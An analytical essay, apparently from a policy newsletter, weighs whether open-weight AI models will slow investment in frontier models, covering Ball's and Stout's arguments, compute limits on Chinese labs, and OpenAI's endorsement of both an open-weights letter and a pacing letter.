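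Ball had already written in June that a laboratory has only a few months after a release to earn back its costs before competition reduces its profit margins (quoted in Willison, 2026). An invented example shows why the length of the lead matters. Suppose a model costs $12 billion to develop and earns $3 billion a month until a free model matches it. With a six-month lead, it earns $18 billion and the company can pay for the next model, but with a three-month lead, it earns only $9 billion and the company loses money.

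Kristian Stout, writing a few days after Ball's post, replied that cheap models need not deter investment. His main example was Linux, a free operating system that does much of what Windows and macOS do. Linux became the foundation of Android phones and much of cloud computing, and companies made their money from the products and services around it. Stout argued that a company may want one layer of a technology to be free because this increases demand for whatever it sells on top. He added that if customers keep paying for the best models, free ones pose little threat, and if they switch, the best models were not worth the extra price.

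Linux shows that free software can coexist with heavy investment, but it is an imperfect match for Ball's claim because many companies could improve Linux gradually and share the work, whereas someone has to pay for a frontier model's training before anyone can use it. Stout's argument implies that sellers of chips and cloud services might pay because free models bring them customers. But they might prefer to fund cheap models that run on many machines rather than an expensive attempt to advance the frontier. Total spending on AI could then grow while development of the best models slowed.

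Stout's point about customers who switch is also consistent with Ball's view, since it is a reason to think the outcome would be fair, and Ball predicted that it would be slow. Stout also argued that Ball can't claim both that the frontier is valuable and that open weights will remove the money needed to reach it. Ball could answer that a model can be very valuable for four months and still not earn enough.

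Neil Chilson, a former Federal Trade Commission official, objected to Ball's definition. According to Chizhik, Chilson argued that putting AI to use and solving real problems is also a kind of acceleration. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it doesn't bear on whether the frontier will slow down. Ball accepted that spreading AI widely might speed things up in the short term but kept his prediction about the long term.

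OpenAI sells closed models, so Ball's employer would benefit if people believed him. Tim Sweeney, who runs the games company Epic, compared him to a taco company warning of the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. But Zvi, who has followed Ball's writing, thought the post was entirely consistent with what Ball had said before joining OpenAI.

The financial evidence is mixed. Google's shares fell 4.4% on the day of the Kimi K3 announcement, and Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe widespread fear that AI models will become a commodity and that the leading laboratories will lose their profits. By then, Chizhik reports, Chinese open models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many different models. Yet Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion. So far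 customers have used free models heavily and still paid a great deal for closed ones, which fits Stout's account better than Ball's.

Growth in investment doesn't refute Ball's claim, because investment might have grown even faster without open models. Zvi accepted that openness reduces the financial reward for innovation, but thought this effect would probably outweigh the others only in a case such as a rule requiring every frontier model to be open. To test Ball's claim, researchers would need to know how long each closed model kept its prices and customers after an open model matched it, and whether investors then invested less in the next one. They could also compare areas where open models are close behind closed ones, such as coding, with areas where they are not.

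If Ball is right, people who want to slow the whole field down have a reason to favour open weights. They might still oppose them because of misuse, and Ball's own position shows that the two views are compatible. In later remarks that Zvi quotes, he wrote that publishing frontier weights was approaching, but had not yet reached, the point where the national security consequences would be too severe.

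### Computing power at the frontier

Ball's argument is about who would pay for the next frontier model. In August, Alexander accepted a simpler argument, that open weights cannot create many new frontier laboratories because few organisations have the computers needed.

Epoch's estimates of the calculations used in training support part of this. Training GPT-5 took about 11 times as many calculations as training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out five months later. But Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference that is again within the margin of error. Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so the ratio is rough. The comparison still suggests that a follower can get close to last year's frontier with a small fraction of the leader's computing power. A shortage of computing power may therefore be a much greater obstacle to leading than to following.

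Events in the autumn were a partial test. After the November rule on renting chips abroad, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag of Chinese models might grow to about nine months, from between three and six. American companies had also tightened their defences against distillation, so a longer lag would not show which measure had caused it. The forecast does not fit easily with Raschka's figure of 93 days for Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the forecast was about future models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may have finished training before the restrictions had much effect.

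If a lack of chips holds Chinese developers back while their access to published weights stays the same, that would be good evidence that computing power is a tighter limit than access to weights. The next two or three Chinese releases should give some indication. They would be weaker evidence about a well-funded American company, which can buy the chips and might save months by starting from someone else's weights.

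### Endorsing both letters

In July 2026 OpenAI signed the companies' letter against restricting open weights and endorsed the employees' letter asking for the means to control the pace of frontier AI development. These positions can seem contradictory, since the companies praised openness for speeding up innovation and the employees worried that AI was moving too fast.

A company can consistently support open models and want to control the pace of frontier development if it thinks that open models mostly spread existing abilities, while the leading laboratories' computing power and automated research determine how fast the frontier advances. The two positions are even more compatible if, as Ball argues, open weights would themselves slow the frontier, though he wrote that in his own name and OpenAI did not give it as a reason.

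OpenAI's behaviour fits the first view. In August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, two days before it released GPT-5 as a hosted model. Epoch gives the open model 141 points and GPT-5 150. The open model was well behind OpenAI's best, so publishing it is unlikely to have moved the frontier. But a company with no interest in pacing would also have withheld the weights of its most valuable product.

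The two positions are harder to reconcile when the open model is at the frontier. If governments and laboratories agreed to slow down automated AI research, they could tell a company to limit what its hosted model does, but they could not limit a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. An agreement would therefore have to restrict the release of open weights, at least for models able to do a large share of AI research.

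The letters also differ on whether to act before harm has been demonstrated. The companies wanted safeguards to respond to demonstrated harms, whereas the employees wanted governments to prepare for a danger before anyone had demonstrated it. Someone who endorses both letters should be able to explain why governments should take precautions over AI research but safeguards for published weights should wait for proof of harm. One possible answer, and Alexander's reason for staying neutral, is that misuse will give some warning while a runaway process of automated research may not. But that answer does not apply to a published model that could itself carry out such research.

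Both letters are general enough for a company to sign without giving anything up. OpenAI could show that its position is consistent by saying whether a pacing agreement should apply to developers of open models and, if so, at what level of model capability.
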